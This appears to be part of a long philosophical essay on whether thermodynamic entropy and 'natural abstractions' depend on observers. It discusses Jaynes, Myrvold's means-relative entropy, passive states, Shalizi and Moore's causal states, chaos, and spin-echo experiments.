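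This brings Jaynes close to his critics. Goldstein and colleagues define entropy as k times the logarithm of the volume of microstates that look the same on the large scale, which is essentially his k ln W′. They see no reason to mention what anyone knows. But they concede that people choose which macrovariables count, and that this leaves a limited human element in entropy.

### When forgetting does no harm

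On the charitable reading, thermodynamic entropy is the uncertainty of an imaginary observer who knows only the current macrovariables. We still need to explain why this observer should predict as well as someone who remembers everything.

With three bits, the predictions of the observer who forgets are not as good as those of the one who remembers. After one more move, the first bit that the observers read is back on the left. The one who remembers can predict it with certainty, while the one who forgets gives even odds.

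Now suppose there are a million bits. For nearly a million steps, each reading reveals a bit that neither observer has seen, so both can only give even odds. Their predictions are the same even though one has a growing record and the other has almost nothing. Both observers reason exactly as they did with three bits, but forgetting is now harmless because old information takes so long to return.

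Shalizi similarly argues that neglecting old measurements of a real system may be a good approximation, depending on the system's dynamics, and in particular on whether they are *mixing*. Mixing dynamics stretch any region of microstates into ever finer threads that spread through all the available microstates, as stirring spreads milk through coffee. The threads have the same total volume as the original region, but coarse measurements can't distinguish them from the whole space they run through. Jaynes had hoped to do statistical mechanics without depending on such facts about the dynamics.

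A simple model of cream in coffee shows how little the details of individual particles matter to the later large-scale picture. In one version in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), every cream particle on an n × n grid moves to one of the four neighbouring cells at random at each step. Someone who looks only at large enough blocks of cells will almost always see close to the expected amount of cream in each. They can calculate the expected amounts from n and the number of steps t, so describing them takes only about log₂ n + log₂ t bits, plus a fixed amount for the instructions. For a 1,000 by 1,000 grid after a million steps, that is about 30 bits plus the instructions, whereas listing every particle's position could take around a million bits. The model assumes that the moves are random, so it can't explain where the randomness comes from. But given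 the randomness, the short description doesn't depend on what anyone knows about the particles.

The quantum case shows more clearly that a system can come to behave as if it were in equilibrium without anyone becoming less certain of its state. An isolated quantum system can be in a single exactly specified state, which has zero entropy in the quantum version of the formula. The state remains exactly specified as the system evolves, so this entropy stays at zero. Goldstein and colleagues cite several theoretical results showing that, under conditions that usually hold, large systems of this kind still come to behave as if they were in thermal equilibrium. Experimenters have seen something similar in a system with as few as six degrees of freedom.

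Even where the dynamics are mixing, discarding details is safe only for predicting the future. *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) points out that one can discard them just as easily when inferring the past. Doing so for a half-mixed cup of coffee leads to the conclusion that the milk was more thoroughly mixed five minutes ago. The laws of motion don't rule this out, since they work equally well in both directions of time. The fact that someone had just poured the milk rules it out. Albert traces such facts about the past back to a very low entropy at the beginning of the universe.

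### Why different minds would agree

Albert's argument about coffee also applies to natural abstractions. If many minds arrive at the concept of temperature, ignorance may give each of them a good reason to use it but can't explain why they all do.

Someone who has not read a memory chip storing a million random bits is missing a million bits of information about it. Someone who knows only the temperature and pressure of a speck of argon containing about 37,000 atoms is missing about as much information about the gas. Yet the summaries that will be useful an hour later are very different, because collisions scramble the details of the gas while the chip keeps its bits. For the gas, the energy, volume and number of atoms are enough to predict nearly everything that anyone could predict. A useful summary of the chip must include nearly all of the million bits, since any of them might still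 be there to read.

The scrambling explains why other details of the gas are no use later, but for observers to agree, the same information must also be present in many parts of the gas. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is redundant in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, so people who sample different parts find the same value. Albert adds in a footnote that we could group microstates in countless ways that wouldn't produce simple laws like those of thermodynamics, and that the grouping our senses use "is no accident". He doesn't say how it came about, but a creature would gain little from sensing quantities that vanished immediately.

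This limits how far a defender of natural abstractions can adopt Jaynes's view of probability. Suppose everyone expects the copying machine to make a mistake one time in ten, but its real error rate is one in a thousand. The tenth copy will then match the original about 99 times in 100, whatever people expected, and those who read copies from separate chains will nearly always agree about the first bit. The third step in the charge against natural abstractions was that the numbers in P represent some observer's information. An observer can have information about an error rate, but the rate must be the machine's real one to explain why minds converge.

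The starting probability a reader assigns to the first bit, by contrast, does not affect what is written on the copy. People who read nearly faithful copies will report the same bit whether they began by thinking a 1 was likely or unlikely. Their starting odds do affect how much they learn from the copy and, if they know that the machine makes mistakes, how far they trust it.

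## Relative to an agent's means, yet not subjective

If a thief takes the pistons that Jaynes's informed chemist uses to separate two kinds of argon, the chemist knows as much about argon as before but can no longer get 3.5 kJ of work from mixing the two kinds. Some philosophers of physics think that most talk about observers in thermodynamics is really about what agents have the means to do, as in this case. They argue that entropy depends on agents only through what they can physically do, and that what someone can do with a set of pistons is an objective fact, just as the pistons' weight is.

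### Maxwell on heat and work

This reply goes back to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Thermodynamics distinguishes two ways of giving a body energy. Pushing a piston into a gas does work on it, while holding a flame under the gas supplies heat. Yet both simply make the molecules move faster. Maxwell wrote in 1878 that heat differs from work only because its motions are too numerous, small and irregular for us to observe. The distinction would vanish if our senses could follow molecules as easily as they follow large bodies.

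A year earlier he had compared the disorder of heat to a notebook. A neatly written notebook doesn't look confused to its owner or to someone who can't read, but it may look hopelessly confused to any other reader. Similarly, energy seems to go to waste only to a being "in the intermediate stage", which can use some forms of energy but not others. A being that could seize every molecule at the right moment would waste nothing, and one that couldn't use energy at all would have no notion of waste.

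The notebook is an awkward comparison, because whether it looks confused depends on the reader's mind. In *The Science of ΘΔcs* (the title uses Maxwell's abbreviation for "thermodynamics"), the philosopher Wayne Myrvold (2020) emphasizes the other half of the passage, about getting hold of energy. He reads Maxwell's demon the same way. The demon opens and shuts a hatch between two boxes of gas so that fast molecules collect in one and slow molecules in the other, heating one box and cooling the other without any work. In Myrvold's view, Maxwell invented it to show that the usual conclusions of thermodynamics hold for those who handle molecules in bulk, but may fail for someone who can handle them one at a time.

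### Entropy for a list of manipulations

Myrvold turns this into a definition. Start with a system, some variables that something outside it can change, such as the position of a piston, and a set M of manipulations. These may include contact with heat reservoirs, bodies that stay at fixed temperatures. If a manipulation takes the system from state a to state b, and the system absorbs heat Q_i from the reservoir at temperature T_i on the way, add up Q_i/T_i over all the reservoirs. Then

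S_M(a → b) = the least upper bound of Σ Q_i/T_i over all manipulations in M that lead from a to b.

The least upper bound is the highest value that the manipulations reach or come arbitrarily close to. In the argon example, a is the separated gas and b the mixed gas. If we pull out the diaphragm, the gas absorbs no heat, which gives a value of 0. If we use the two special pistons, the gas absorbs 3.5 kJ at 300 K, which gives 11.5 J/K. So the entropy change is 11.5 J/K if M includes the pistons and 0 if it doesn't.

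The laws of physics don't specify the set M, so entropy in this sense isn't a property of the gas alone. But once someone has specified M, physics determines how the gas responds to each manipulation. Myrvold thinks people call such a quantity subjective because they assume that whatever doesn't belong to a system by itself must be in somebody's mind. People don't even have to be able to carry out the manipulations. Climate modellers vary volcanic emissions in their models to find out how much they affect the climate, although nobody can control a volcano.

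*Relative information at the foundation of physics* (2013) replaces the agent with a second physical system, and argues that the relevant way of grouping microstates depends on how that system interacts with the gas. If the second system responds only to certain macrovariables, thermodynamics correctly describes the exchanges between the two, whether or not anyone observes them.

Myrvold's definition also distinguishes being able to see a difference from being able to use it. Two gases might differ in colour, so that anyone could tell the mixed state from the unmixed one, but if no available manipulation acts differently on them, mixing them wastes no work and adds no entropy. A more familiar case is a can of paint, which contains blobs of pigment, perhaps no two of which have exactly the same number of atoms. If physical differences between particles were enough to create an entropy of mixing,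 we could raise and lower the entropy of the paint by sliding a partition in and out. We can't, because we have nothing that sorts the blobs one by one.

The sudden drop in mixing entropy that puzzled Gibbs also depends on the choice of M. Myrvold compares it to ants crawling at different speeds up a hill one metre high. With unlimited time, every ant that moves climbs the full metre, however slow it is, while an ant with zero speed climbs nothing. Similar gases take longer to separate, but the usual definition allows unlimited time. With a limit of one hour, the recoverable work could shrink gradually as the gases became more alike.

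Myrvold's account also provides an answer to Shalizi's example of a careful observer whose uncertainty about a gas keeps falling. Suppose a gas was in the left half of its box an hour ago and has since spread out. Someone who remembers this knows a great deal about the microstate, since only a tiny fraction of the microstates now available could have come from the left half. But pistons and heat reservoirs respond to the gas just as they would if it had always filled the box. Myrvold therefore defines a coarse-grained entropy as the highest entropy of any distribution that gives the same average work and heat under every manipulation in M. This is the entropy that limits how much work the gas can supply, and it can rise even if an observer forgets nothing.

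Whether a loss of magnetization counts as an increase in entropy depends on the laboratory's equipment. A laboratory with Hahn's radio pulse can bring the magnetization back, so it needn't count the loss as an increase in entropy, whereas a laboratory without the pulse can't recover it.

Yet some limits hold for every M of a very broad kind. Myrvold proves that no engine working in a cycle between reservoirs at 600 K and 300 K can, on average, turn more than half the heat it takes from the hot one into work, even if it can move single molecules. Robertson and Prunkl point out that scientists can now manipulate individual molecules, yet the maximum efficiency of engines has not changed. They use this against Maxwell's view that only clumsiness kept people from beating the second law. Myrvold's theorem assumes that the reservoirs start out uncorrelated with the engine and have the canonical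 distribution, and a being that tracked every molecule in a reservoir would have no reason to treat it as a reservoir of this kind.

### Bees, clocks and Nozick's test

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a feature of the world is objective to the extent that it stays the same across perspectives. The look of a flower is not very objective by this standard, because bumblebees and people see flowers differently. Entropy does not seem very objective either. In Robertson and Prunkl's version of the mixing story, only Alice has membranes that separate the gases, so she and Bob assign the mixing different entropies.

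Physicists can state such differences without mentioning anyone's beliefs by using a *resource theory*. This specifies a fixed list of allowed operations and a set of "free" states, which are available in unlimited amounts. Any state that the allowed operations can't produce from free states is a resource. For some natural choices of operations and free states, a quantum version of the second law follows. Alice and Bob then differ in their allowed operations. Even so, Philippe Faist and Renato Renner, who found a way to convert one observer's description into another's, say that their framework treats thermodynamics as a subjective theory.

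Robertson and Prunkl reply with a comparison to special relativity. Suppose a clock on a spaceship ticks once a second, and the ship passes Earth at six tenths of the speed of light. For people on Earth, successive ticks are 1.25 seconds and 0.75 light-seconds apart. For the crew, they are 1 second apart and happen in the same place. Both groups get the same result if they square the time and subtract the square of the distance, since 1.25² − 0.75² = 1² − 0². Physicists call this quantity the spacetime interval. On a strict reading of Nozick's test, the interval is objective and the time between ticks is less so.

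But everyone agrees that the time is 1.25 seconds in Earth's frame. The time and distance in a named frame convey the same facts as the interval, only less elegantly. Robertson and Prunkl conclude that the time between ticks is less fundamental than the interval but no less objective. They say the same about entropies that are relative to a list of operations.

The comparison shows that a quantity can be relative without being subjective, but it fits Alice and Bob less well. The crew and the people on Earth can each convert their own times and distances into the other's, so neither side knows more about the ticks. Alice can ignore her membranes and work out what Bob will find, but Bob can't work out from his description of a uniform gas how much of each kind there is.

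### States that yield no work

Robertson and Prunkl also argue that the distinction between heat and work does not depend on a human point of view. In quantum theory, a system's average energy can change because someone varies an external field, which counts as work, or because the system interacts with its environment, which counts as heat. These averages depend on quantum probabilities, which most physicists and philosophers regard as the most objective kind of probability.

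Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, think that appeals to quantum probability misdiagnose the problem. They think thermodynamics looks subjective because it is relational, and that better probabilities won't change this. They want to replace the choice between "objective" and "subjective" with finer categories, including epistemic, relational and means-relative. In the ordinary senses of these words, how sure someone is of a gas's temperature is epistemic, whether heat will flow between two bodies is relational, and how much work Alice can get from her gases is means-relative.

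Their main example is *passivity*, which leads to the canonical distribution (the Gibbs state, in quantum theory) without any appeal to ignorance.

**One system.** Take an isolated quantum system with known energy levels. An experimenter may vary the external fields in any way and must finally return them to their starting values. In quantum theory, the result is a reversible transformation U of the system's state ρ. If H is the operator for energy, the average work that the experimenter gains is the fall in average energy,

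W = Tr(ρH) − Tr(UρU†H).

The state is *passive* if no U makes W positive. For a system with definite probabilities for its energy levels, this requires only that a higher level is never more probable than a lower one. If one were, exchanging the two levels would release energy.

Many passive states are not thermal. Suppose a system has levels with energies 0, 1 and 3, occupied with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. No operation on one such system yields work. Two copies, though, have a total energy of 3 when one is in the lowest level and the other in the highest, and 2 when both are in the middle level. The table compares the single-system state with the thermal state that has the same average energy.

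| State | Energy 0 | Energy 1 | Energy 3 | First copy at bottom, second at top (total 3) | Both in middle (total 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive only | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Thermal | 0.507 | 0.340 | 0.153 | 0.078 | 0.116 |

In the first row, the combination with more energy is also more probable. An operation that exchanges the two combinations lowers the average energy by (0.12 − 0.04) × (3 − 2) = 0.08. In the second row, the same exchange would raise it.

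A state is *completely passive* if no operation on any number of copies yields work. As *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2024) explains, the only completely passive states are Gibbs states, with probabilities proportional to e^(−E/kT), provided the system has a single lowest level. Gibbs states qualify because the exponential makes the probability of any combination of levels depend only on its total energy and fall as that energy rises, so no exchange between combinations can yield work. In the first row of the table, by contrast, the probability drops to a third between the lower two levels and doesn't drop at all between the upper two. The two pairs of levels therefore behave as though they had different temperatures, and that difference can run an engine.

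Jaynes obtained the same distribution by maximizing entropy for a given average energy, and the two derivations are closely related. The Gibbs state also has the lowest average energy of all states with its entropy. The experimenter's reversible operations can't change the entropy, so they can't lower its average energy.

Maroney (2007), in *The Physical Basis of the Gibbs-von Neumann entropy*, also argues that bodies in thermal equilibrium must be passive. If they weren't, someone could isolate a body, extract some energy, let it warm up again in its surroundings, and repeat this forever. The argument relies on the impossibility of perpetual motion and does not explain how bodies come to equilibrium. *The geometry of passivity for quantum systems* (2019) likewise uses passivity to characterize Gibbs states and leaves open when systems reach them.

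Passivity is relative to an agent's means. Someone who can operate on only one system at a time gets no energy from the first state in the table, while someone who can operate on pairs gets 0.08 units per pair. Passivity is also relative to an operator, as *The second law and beyond in microscopic quantum setups* (2018) points out. The operator is usually the one for energy, and a state can be passive with respect to one operator but not another.

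It is less clear whether passivity avoids all worries about probability, because the definition applies to states that already contain probabilities. That alone doesn't make passivity a claim about minds. Myrvold (2024), in *On the Relation of the Laws of Thermodynamics to Statistical Mechanics*, notes that someone who says it will probably rain tomorrow is still talking about the weather. But suppose a machine puts each of many atoms into one of the three levels at random, with the thermal probabilities, and keeps a log. The atoms are completely passive for someone without the log, but someone with it can bring every atom down to the lowest level and gain 0.8 units per atom on average. Information therefore still matters, but as a record that a device can use, as with Szilard's engine.

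### Which variables predict their own future

An agent's means don't determine which quantities it should track. Jaynes required the chosen variables to have reproducible connections with one another, and he took an unexpected result as a sign that a variable was missing.

For example, an iron bar placed in the same magnetic field at the same temperature on two different days may have different magnetizations, because its magnetization depends on the fields it was in earlier. Field and temperature alone therefore fail Jaynes's test. If we also include the bar's current magnetization, we no longer need its history to predict what it will do next.

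Jaynes's test reveals that something is missing without identifying it, and it doesn't catch variables that are useless. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, give a procedure that does both. An observer chooses what to measure and records a series of readings. Two histories of readings then go into the same class if they give the same probabilities for everything the observer might read in the future:

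past ~ past′ if P(future | past) = P(future | past′).

Shalizi and Moore call these classes *causal states*. Someone who knows the current class can predict future readings as well as someone who knows the entire history, and no coarser grouping of histories has this property. The grouping is unique, apart from exceptions with zero probability. Once the observer has chosen what to measure, the system's dynamics determine the causal states.

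| What the observer measures | What good prediction requires |
| --- | --- |
| Pressure, volume and temperature of a gas near equilibrium | Nothing more |
| Position of a particle moving at constant velocity | Adding the velocity |
| Magnetic field around a piece of iron | Adding the magnetization |
| Direction of the rod-shaped molecules in a liquid crystal, as an arrow | Ignoring which end has the arrowhead |
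| Pressure and energy of a litre of gas, once a year | Dropping both, because old readings are useless |

The observer of the three rotating bits has eight causal states, one for each complete sequence, and can't make do with a shorter summary.

Shalizi and Moore consider a cubic centimetre of argon in which only the internal energy fluctuates. Specifying that energy takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of them, or 87%, help predict the energy a millisecond later. Specifying the microstate takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them help predict the microstate just a nanosecond later. Thermodynamic variables therefore predict their own future values far more efficiently than the molecular details do. Shalizi and Moore use this comparison to define when a higher level of description emerges from a lower one.

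Causal states are closely related to natural latents. Past and future readings are independent given the causal state, so it satisfies Wentworth and Lorell's mediation condition. By their theorem, it must determine any summary recoverable from the past alone and also from the future alone. The causal state may also contain information that no such summary does. Suppose someone picks one of Ann's two kinds of coin from a bag and keeps tossing it. The causal state is the number of heads so far minus the number of tails, because this difference fixes the odds on the bias. A long run of future tosses reveals the bias but not the earlier difference, so only the bias is approximately a natural latent.

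Different measurements can lead to different causal states for the same system. Someone who measures a fluid's density at every point will need local densities to predict the readings, while someone who measures only totals may not. Both descriptions can be correct, and Shalizi and Moore conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions."

Shalizi and Moore also list things they can't explain. One is why temperature is a good macrovariable for almost everything, when most quantities are useful for only a few kinds of material. A believer in natural abstractions would especially want to know this, since temperature is the best example of a concept that seems to work for everyone. Another is why one may treat a large mechanical system as random. They don't accept maximum entropy as the justification. They expect the justification to come from the rapid mixing of molecular motions, together with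 the assumption that the world's initial conditions were in no way special.

### The same law at every resolution

If observers with different instruments get different entropies, they might also be expected to find different laws. Rubino, Brukner and Manzano (2025), in *Coarse-grained quantum thermodynamics*, show that they don't have to. They imagine an instrument that can't resolve energy differences below some size, so that it sorts a system's energy levels into slots. If slot J contains N_J levels and has a total probability p_J, the observer spreads p_J evenly over those levels. The entropy of the result is

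S = −Σ p_J log(p_J/N_J),

which physicists call *observational entropy*. For example, suppose four levels have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. An instrument that distinguishes all four gives an entropy of 1.36 bits. One that can only tell the lower two from the upper two gives 1.72 bits, because it treats the first two levels as having a probability of 0.4 each.

Work also depends on the instrument's resolution, and a process that looks irreversible with one instrument may look reversible with another. Yet every observer finds that the average work needed to drive a system from one thermal state to another is at least the difference in free energy (the energy available as work at a given temperature). Rubino and colleagues derive this and several related laws for any resolution.

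Part of this agreement comes from how they set up the description. The instrument's readings don't determine which energy to assign to a slot, so they choose the value that keeps the coarse description consistent with the second law. For a slot with levels at 0 and 1 and kT = 1, that value is 0.38 rather than the levels' average, 0.5. At a different temperature, the same slot gets a different energy. A consistent description therefore exists at every resolution, but an observer who simply used the average energy in each slot would not have one.

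*Of dice and men* (2013) makes a similar claim about reference measures. Observers who start from different weightings of the possibilities assign different entropies, but the laws of thermodynamics keep the same form, just as the laws of mechanics do in different inertial frames. This only partly resolves the dispute between an agent who weights speeds evenly and one who weights energies evenly, because they can agree on the second law and still disagree about the probability that a particular ball is fast.

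*Relativity of Observation* (Ichiki, 2026) applies the comparison with relativity to the multipliers λ, which served as the abstractions in Wentworth's maximum entropy formula. A thermometer measures the multiplier for energy at equilibrium, but it is unclear what instrument would measure it away from equilibrium. Ichiki's theoretical proposal is to calibrate the instruments at equilibrium, change the conditions in small steps, and readjust the instruments after each step so that the responses of different quantities to one another remain symmetric. The measured values then depend on the procedure as well as the system, but anyone who follows the procedure should get the same values.

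### A right answer for each set of means

Applied to abstractions, these results mean that a summary of a system is natural relative to a set of means, including what an agent can measure and control, how precisely, and over what period. Pressure, volume and temperature summarize a gas well for someone who reads ordinary gauges every minute, but the gas may have no useful summary for someone who reads them once a year.

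A good deal of Wentworth's original claim survives this change. People can be wrong about which summary suits their means. The colour of a gas tank doesn't predict its pressure, however confident someone is that it does. An outsider with entirely different senses could work out the right summary from a description of the instruments and the dynamics. Agents with different means can also often understand one another, because the one with finer instruments can blur the readings to recover the other's summary, as Alice can by not using her membranes.

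The claim that there are natural abstractions "independent of any observer" fails if it means that the system alone determines a single list of them. Wentworth had largely accepted this in his conversation with Soto, and the relational account makes his concession precise. Whether different agents converge on the same abstractions is a separate question about how far their means overlap.

Means don't completely replace information either. Ann and Clara can toss a coin and count heads equally well, but only Ann, who doesn't know the bias, needs a summary. Shalizi and Moore's method shows that we also have to specify the process that produces the readings. If the process is one particular coin tossed forever, the tosses are independent and there is a single causal state, which carries no information. If it begins with a draw from a bag that contains both kinds of coin in equal numbers, the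 count matters. Each answer is a fact about a process. But if there is no bag, and Ann just doesn't know which kind of coin she is holding, her even odds describe only her information. Myrvold deliberately leaves open what the probabilities in his own theory mean, so his account doesn't settle this case.

The relational account also risks making naturalness too easy to achieve. For almost any strange grouping of microstates, one can imagine a device that responds only to that grouping, and the grouping might count as natural relative to that device. Shalizi and Moore admit that even the extra variables their method calls for may be impossible to measure. To keep "natural" from applying to nearly everything, a defender has to show that physics rules out most of these devices.

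## Limits of knowledge that all physical observers share

Physics rules out infinitely precise instruments and observers large enough to record everything else. If these limits restrict everyone in much the same way, observers may differ too little for the charge to matter. Wentworth gave a similar reply on AXRP when Filan asked how anyone could be uncertain in a deterministic world, where the state of one part seems to determine the state of every other.

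He answered that instruments have finite precision, that chaos magnifies the resulting measurement errors, and that an observer has too few atoms to encode the state of the rest of the world.

### Errors on a billiard table

Wentworth explained the first two steps with billiard balls that roll without friction. With a ruler and a good eye, a person can locate a ball to about a tenth of a millimetre, but can't tell whether it is a nanometre further to the right. When two balls collide, a small error in the point of contact becomes an error in direction, which grows into a larger error in position as the balls roll on. Wentworth's rough figure is that each collision doubles the error. An error of size ε then reaches size L after

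n = log₂(L/ε)

collisions. A nanometre grows to five centimetres, nearly the width of a ball, in about 26 collisions. After that, the observer can't say which ball will hit which. Measuring a thousand times more precisely buys only ten more collisions.

Albrecht and Phillips (2012) estimate in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* that each collision multiplies the error by 1 + 2l/r, where r is the ball's radius and l is the distance it rolls between collisions. For a radius of 2.9 cm and a distance of 1 m, the factor is about 70, so assuming that the error only doubles understates its growth.

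| Initial error | Collisions to reach 5 cm, if the error doubles | Collisions to reach 5 cm, if it grows 70-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 mm (ruler and eye) | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 nanometre | 25.6 | 4.2 |
| 1 picometre | 35.5 | 5.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m (quantum limit) | 49.8 | 8.1 |

The limit in the last row applies to every observer. In quantum theory, the more precisely a ball's position is fixed, the less definite its sideways speed becomes. Albrecht and Phillips calculate that the best compromise between the two leaves an error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m at the next collision, a few hundredths of the width of a proton. An observer with the best physically possible measurement can therefore predict about eight collisions ahead, compared with one or two using a ruler.

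For air, the corresponding error is already about 18 times the radius of a molecule before the first collision. No observer, even one with perfect instruments, can therefore predict which molecule a given one will hit next.

Chaos can also bring observers' probabilities together. Suppose a quantity between 0 and 1 doubles at each step and loses its whole-number part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. One agent starts with even weights over the quantity, and another starts with even weights over its square. They give it probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75 of exceeding one half, just as the agents who started from even weights over speeds and over energies did. For the quantity's value ten steps later, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5002, so the agents' initial disagreement barely affects this prediction, even though neither has learned anything.

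### Does quantum theory supply the probabilities?

Albrecht and Phillips go further and argue that every probability people successfully use for physical randomness comes from quantum uncertainty. Their example is a coin toss. The timing of nerve signals varies by about a millisecond. They trace this variation to the jostling of molecules in the nerve cells, and so to quantum effects. For a small coin tossed and caught at typical speeds, it changes the number of turns by about half a turn, enough to make heads and tails equally likely. If this is right, the probabilities come from physics and don't represent an observer's information.

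The physicist Sean Carroll suggested a bet on the millionth digit of π as a counterexample, since no quantum event can affect that digit. Albrecht and Phillips reply that such a bet is fair only if whoever picks the digit's position picks it without regard to the digit's value. They think people rely on quantum noise, in a brain or a roulette wheel, to make that choice independent of the value.

The reply explains why a long series of such bets would come out even, but not what odds to give on one digit that somebody has already picked, when one person has looked it up and another hasn't. The same problem arises with coins, since perhaps nobody can predict a toss, but once the coin has landed, someone who looks at it knows more than someone who doesn't. Albrecht and Phillips also exclude the probability that a theory is correct, which they regard as a scientist's state of mind. Ann's even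 odds on the two kinds of coin seem to be that sort of probability if no random process chose her coin.

### Too few atoms

Filan further objected that if billiard balls respond so sensitively to one another, each is in effect an excellent measuring device. He asked why he isn't one too, since he is also part of the physical world. He also accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, in which the world as a whole is deterministic and two different states never develop into the same later state.

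Wentworth answered that information is lost between the world and the observations, because many states of the balls look the same to an observer. Chaos doesn't recover that information. Suppose we write a chaotic quantity in binary and can see only its first ten digits. Over time, those ten come to depend on later and later digits of the original number, perhaps on the first hundred, but ten digits can't store a hundred. For example, a visible digit might be 1 whenever an odd number of the original hundred were 1s. Changing any one of the hundred would then change the visible digit, but we could learn nothing about any particular one from that digit unless we knew all the others.

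He also proposed a way to measure what an observer knows in a deterministic world. Filan guesses where the balls are, and someone else measures their positions to the nanometre. Comparing the guesses with the measurements over many trials shows how much information the guesses contained. Others can therefore check how ignorant Filan is, although the result still describes only Filan.

A human body contains thousands of moles of atoms, and the rest of the universe contains vastly more. In the third step, Wentworth argued that the body's atoms therefore can't encode both their own state and everything else's, unless the rest of the universe has some extremely simple structure.

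This alone doesn't show that anyone must be ignorant about a billiard table. A few dozen numbers are enough to describe sixteen balls, and even a litre of air contains only about 0.04 moles of molecules. The size limit matters for small systems because nothing is perfectly isolated. The gravity of a 70-kilogram bystander a metre away shifts a freely rolling ball by about two nanometres in one second. An observer who knows the balls' positions to a picometre must therefore also track the people in the room, and one with still better measurements would have to track more distant objects.

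Filan then asked whether, according to thermodynamics, the universe began in a state of low entropy. Wentworth replied, "Not that I know of." Filan asked whether such a state would be easy to encode, and they moved on without settling it.

The question matters because a low-entropy beginning is a standard assumption in explanations of why entropy rises, including Albert's. It also concerns the exception Wentworth made for a simple structure. Part of the answer is that low entropy still leaves an enormous number of possible microstates. For example, confining a mole of argon to half its container reduces the missing information only from about 27 bits per atom to about 26.

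But if the world began in a state simple enough to write down completely, then under deterministic laws that short description would determine everything later, just as a short program determines a million digits of π. An observer could then contain a description of the whole world, and counting atoms would not rule this out. Working out the consequences would presumably take far more computation than anyone inside the world could do. And if the many-worlds interpretation is right, the description would cover every branch, so observers would still have to look around to learn which branch they were in. Wentworth's third step therefore also requires either a limit on computation or quantum branching.

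### Order that comes back

Two observers who can't see any order in a system may still differ in their ability to recover it. The classic demonstration is Hahn's *Spin Echoes* (1950), in which a radio pulse brought nuclear spins back into step, mainly those of hydrogen nuclei in liquids such as glycerine. A first pulse set the spins turning together, a second followed after a time τ, and the magnetization returned at time 2τ. The strength of this echo depended on how much the nuclei had disturbed one another and how far the molecules had drifted into places with a different field.

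In *Information in statistical physics*, Balian compares the experimenter to a conjurer who knows that a pack of cards only looks shuffled. The remaining order lies in the match between each spin's direction and the field at its location, and anyone else would find it extremely hard to spot. The experimenter doesn't know the individual directions either, but only needs to know the sample's history and apply one pulse to all of it. So an observer far too small to encode the spins can still recover their order, because the spins themselves store the information.

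Hahn's spins hardly affected one another, so their order was not very deeply hidden. In solids, neighbouring spins interact, and the order becomes hidden in correlations among more and more of them, much as it does when the molecules of a gas collide. Experimenters have reversed this process too. Balian describes a sequence of radio pulses called a "magic sandwich", which makes the spins behave as though their interactions had changed sign and become half as strong. The spins then retrace their past, taking twice as long as the scrambling did.

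How far the reversal can go is an open question. Zangara and Pastawski (2017), in *Loschmidt echo in many-spin systems*, point out that small imperfections and uncontrolled surroundings always spoil it to some extent. Sánchez, Chattah and Pastawski (2021), in *Emergent decoherence induced by quantum chaos in a many-body system*, tested whether reducing these errors helps. They used about 10²³ spins in adamantane, a crystalline hydrocarbon, and varied the strength of the interactions while the errors stayed roughly constant. Once the interactions dominated, the echo always fell to half its size after six to seven times the scrambling time. If the errors alone had set the limit, making them smaller relative to the interactions should have let the echo survive more scrambling.

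Sánchez and colleagues take this as evidence that very large systems have an intrinsic irreversibility that better control can't remove. They acknowledge that most physicists would expect the information to survive. If Sánchez and colleagues are right, all experimenters share a limit on recovering order, but it only takes effect after several scrambling times.

In smaller systems, a skilled experimenter can have a large advantage. In *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics*, Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2025) ran randomly varied sequences of operations on a quantum processor and measured how much the readings differed between sequences. With ordinary measurements, the spread fell below 0.01 after nine cycles. When they repeatedly ran the operations forwards and backwards, it was still above 0.01 after more than 20 cycles. So someone who could reverse the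 operations could still detect details that no longer affected ordinary readings.

John Blatt argued in 1959 that spin echoes undermine *coarse-graining*, the practice of describing a system only down to a certain level of detail. He thought the practice relied on finer measurements being impossible, and Hahn had shown that they were possible. Lavis (2004), in *The Spin-Echo System Reconsidered*, replies that coarse-graining is justified because any large-scale description of matter needs a boundary between large and small, wherever one draws it, and not because we are unable to measure finer details. Lavis also simulated 500 rotating magnets and found that slightly changing their speeds at the moment of reversal destroyed the echo.

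Lavis's reply defends coarse-graining as a method, but people with different equipment can still have good reason to coarse-grain differently. In *Incomplete descriptions and relevant entropies*, Balian concludes that once an experimenter can apply the pulse, the description has to include the individual spins as well as the total magnetization. Someone without the equipment has nothing to add to the description of a sample with no magnetization. Hahn had reason to keep track of the time since the first pulse, because he could use it to predict when the signal would return.

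### Things that don't scramble

Much of the world isn't chaotic. If a safe has a million possible combinations, its owner has about 20 bits of information that a burglar lacks. The owner will still have that advantage in a year, whereas on a billiard table, someone measuring with a laser would within seconds lose any advantage over someone measuring with a ruler. Knowledge about letters, fossils and the bias of a coin also gives a lasting advantage.

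Whether something scrambles depends on how long one waits. Balian notes that matter can seem to be in equilibrium when something is only preventing it from changing further. In complete equilibrium, nuclear reactions would have turned all light and heavy nuclei into iron, but electrical repulsion keeps nuclei apart, so chemists can treat the amount of each element as fixed. Such a fixed quantity is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, and one observer can also know it while another remains ignorant of it for a very long time.

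However, lasting differences in knowledge are often easy to remove. The burglar can learn the combination from a note in the owner's desk, and Ann can learn her coin's bias by tossing it. Chaos makes everyone ignorant of the same details, and lasting records let observers learn what others already know, but only if they can get at those records.

### Observers who couple to different variables

All this assumes that observers deal with the same quantities and differ only in precision, control or access. In *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, Rovelli (2015) considers observers who deal with different quantities.

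Imagine a large number of balls that have been bouncing around a box for a long time. At noon, we paint every ball in the right half yellow. By one o'clock the yellow balls have spread out, and their average position has moved from the right-hand side to the middle. For anything that interacts with the balls only through this average, entropy has increased.

Now suppose we had instead painted red the balls that would be in the left half at one o'clock. At noon the red balls are spread throughout the box, and an hour later they are all on the left. For anything that responds only to the red average, entropy has decreased or, equivalently, increases towards the past. Yet the balls move exactly the same way in both cases.

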